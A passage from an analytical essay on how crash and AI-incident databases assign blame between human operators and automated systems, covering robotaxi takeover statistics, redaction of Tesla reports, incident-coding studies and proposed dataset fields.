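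Wiacek (2026), *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, includes counts of rear-end crashes and same-direction sideswipes involving robotaxis. When a safety driver had deliberately taken over, the robotaxi hit the other vehicle in 14 of 45 such crashes (31 percent). Without a safety driver, it did so in 14 of 504 (3 percent). Safety drivers take over when they see trouble coming, so they inherit the most dangerous situations, and the higher rate doesn't show that intervening makes matters worse. To separate a bad takeover from a late rescue, analysts would need to know how close the car was to a collision when the person took control.

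One report describes a car that stopped itself in a parking lot because another vehicle was reversing towards it. The safety driver took over and backed away, but the other vehicle kept coming and hit the front of the car. The crash counts under the order because the system had been on seconds earlier, but it isn't obvious that either the system or the safety driver did anything wrong.

In many of the crashes, neither the human operator nor the software was doing much. Wiacek found that about 60 percent of the vehicles driving themselves were standing still when the crash happened, and that other vehicles usually ran into them. Jang describes a similar pattern in early test reports from California, citing a 2017 analysis by Favarò and colleagues in which most crashes were rear-end collisions with the automated car in front. These studies record which vehicle struck the other, but that doesn't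 show whether the person or the software was responsible for the automated car's behaviour.

Remote staff are harder to classify. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise never did and entered "remote" instead. Counting only "none" gives 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's. Adding the "remote" reports gives 576. The "remote" label doesn't show whether, in those 120 extra crashes, a remote employee was steering the car or was only available to respond to its requests for guidance.

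### Counting causes in AI incidents

For AI systems in general, researchers mostly use the AI Incident Database, a public archive that held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its entries come from news articles, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that finding the precise causes of an incident takes information that developers have little incentive to share.

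Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from this database and a similar one. They recorded the human or technical failure closest to the harm, and could record several for one incident. They recorded failures in how people used the AI 301 times, in development and evaluation 118 times, and in design 112 times.

Malicious use, such as scams with faked video, accounts for 198 of the use-related failures, and another 80 involve people using AI where others didn't expect or want it. Only 23 fall into the category closest to poor supervision, in which someone used AI for professional work and failed to check the result, so those figures don't mean that careless operators cause most of the harm. The study also provides almost no evidence about agents that delete databases, because only three of the 499 incidents involved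 AI that produced code.

Li and colleagues handle shared failure well. When someone submitted false AI-generated information to a court, the researchers recorded one failure by the system, for inventing the information, and another by the person, for not checking it. But their published list of failure categories has none for undetermined causes, although they acknowledge that they often couldn't infer causation from the reports.

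MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* is larger but has similar limits. It uses a language model to classify the whole database, and the share of incidents it attributes to humans instead of AI has risen every year since 2021. Generators of video, voice and images now account for about half of reported incidents, so the rise probably reflects more deepfakes rather than worse supervision. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of eight language models against two expert reviewers, but the test covered only ten incidents, far too few to establish how often the labels are right.

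### Why the counts mislead

Cars that transmit data generate more reports. A maker whose cars send an alert after every airbag deployment learns of crashes that another maker hears about only if the owner complains. For this reason, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the data as representative. Tesla can fairly object when critics compare its total with that of a rival whose cars transmit less data. But NHTSA concluded in its Autopilot investigation that connectivity did not fully explain the difference, and that Tesla combined unusually weak checks on drivers with a system that could be used in many conditions.

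The robotaxi companies, which are interested parties, also write the crash narratives. Jang had a language model read these narratives and decide which vehicle had struck the other, regardless of fault. The model could answer "undetermined", though Jang doesn't report how often it did. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that answer in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording. Some of the gap may be the model's error, and 26 is a small number, but the narratives also leave out facts. In 46 percent of the crashes where another field named a police agency, the coding of the narratives missed the police because the narrative never mentioned them.

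Collections of incidents omit successful interventions. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes, drivers correct 990 of them, and the other ten end in crashes. A crash database would contain only those ten cases, so drivers would have failed in every recorded case despite succeeding 99 percent of the time. Logs of AI agents could avoid this bias because they can record the dangerous commands that people rejected, but a database built from news stories won't include those commands.

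"Human error" is also an easy code to apply when little is known about an incident. An analyst can find a driver lapse in almost any Level 2 crash that an attentive person could have avoided. In Buena Vista, people outside Tesla had no reason to consider another explanation. The opposite mistake is to treat every crash reported under the 30-second rule as a software failure.

### The defence of redaction

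Makers can argue that, without redaction, a competitor could use thousands of detailed narratives, sorted by software version, to find a system's weaknesses. They can also argue that NHTSA can still find defects because it receives the full text. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that real trade secrets may need protection, but objects that the rule lets companies hide critical details of a crash.

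This defence justifies removing some sentences from some reports. The order tells companies to keep their requests narrow and lets them bracket individual words in a narrative. But Electrek found that Tesla withholds the same three fields in 99.9 percent of its reports. Waymo's narratives are public in enough detail for Jang to code them. Tesla published the pedal position and speed from Katy, so it is hard to see why the same two facts would be trade secrets in Buena Vista.

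### What a useful dataset would contain

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that studying incidents in bulk requires a common set of categories and a common reporting system. To say how often the operator, the system or both failed, a dataset on vehicles would need:

- whether the system was on when the hazard appeared, at each handover and at impact, with times
- when an attentive person could have seen the hazard, and when the system detected it
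- every warning and takeover request, and what the system did with the brakes and steering
- where the operator was looking, and what they did with the wheel and pedals
- whether remote staff were watching, advising or driving
- what the operator had been told to do
- who supplied each fact, and whether anyone independent had checked it
- separate codes for failure by the operator, the system and anyone else, each with "undetermined" as an option
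- the distance driven with the system on, and the number of near misses and successful interventions.

With the separate codes, an analyst could record that both had failed, or that neither had. For AI agents, the number of commands run would replace distance, and a dangerous command that someone refused would count as a successful intervention.

Collecting all this for every crash would be expensive and intrusive, but a random sample would be enough. If investigators examined 400 driver-assistance crashes as closely as the one in Katy, they could estimate the share caused by operator failure to within about five percentage points, excluding crashes where they couldn't determine whether the operator failed. They would have to draw the sample from police reports, because makers whose cars transmit little data report a smaller share of their crashes. Police often can't tell whether driver assistance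 was on, so the method depends on cars recording it, as the NTSB has asked.
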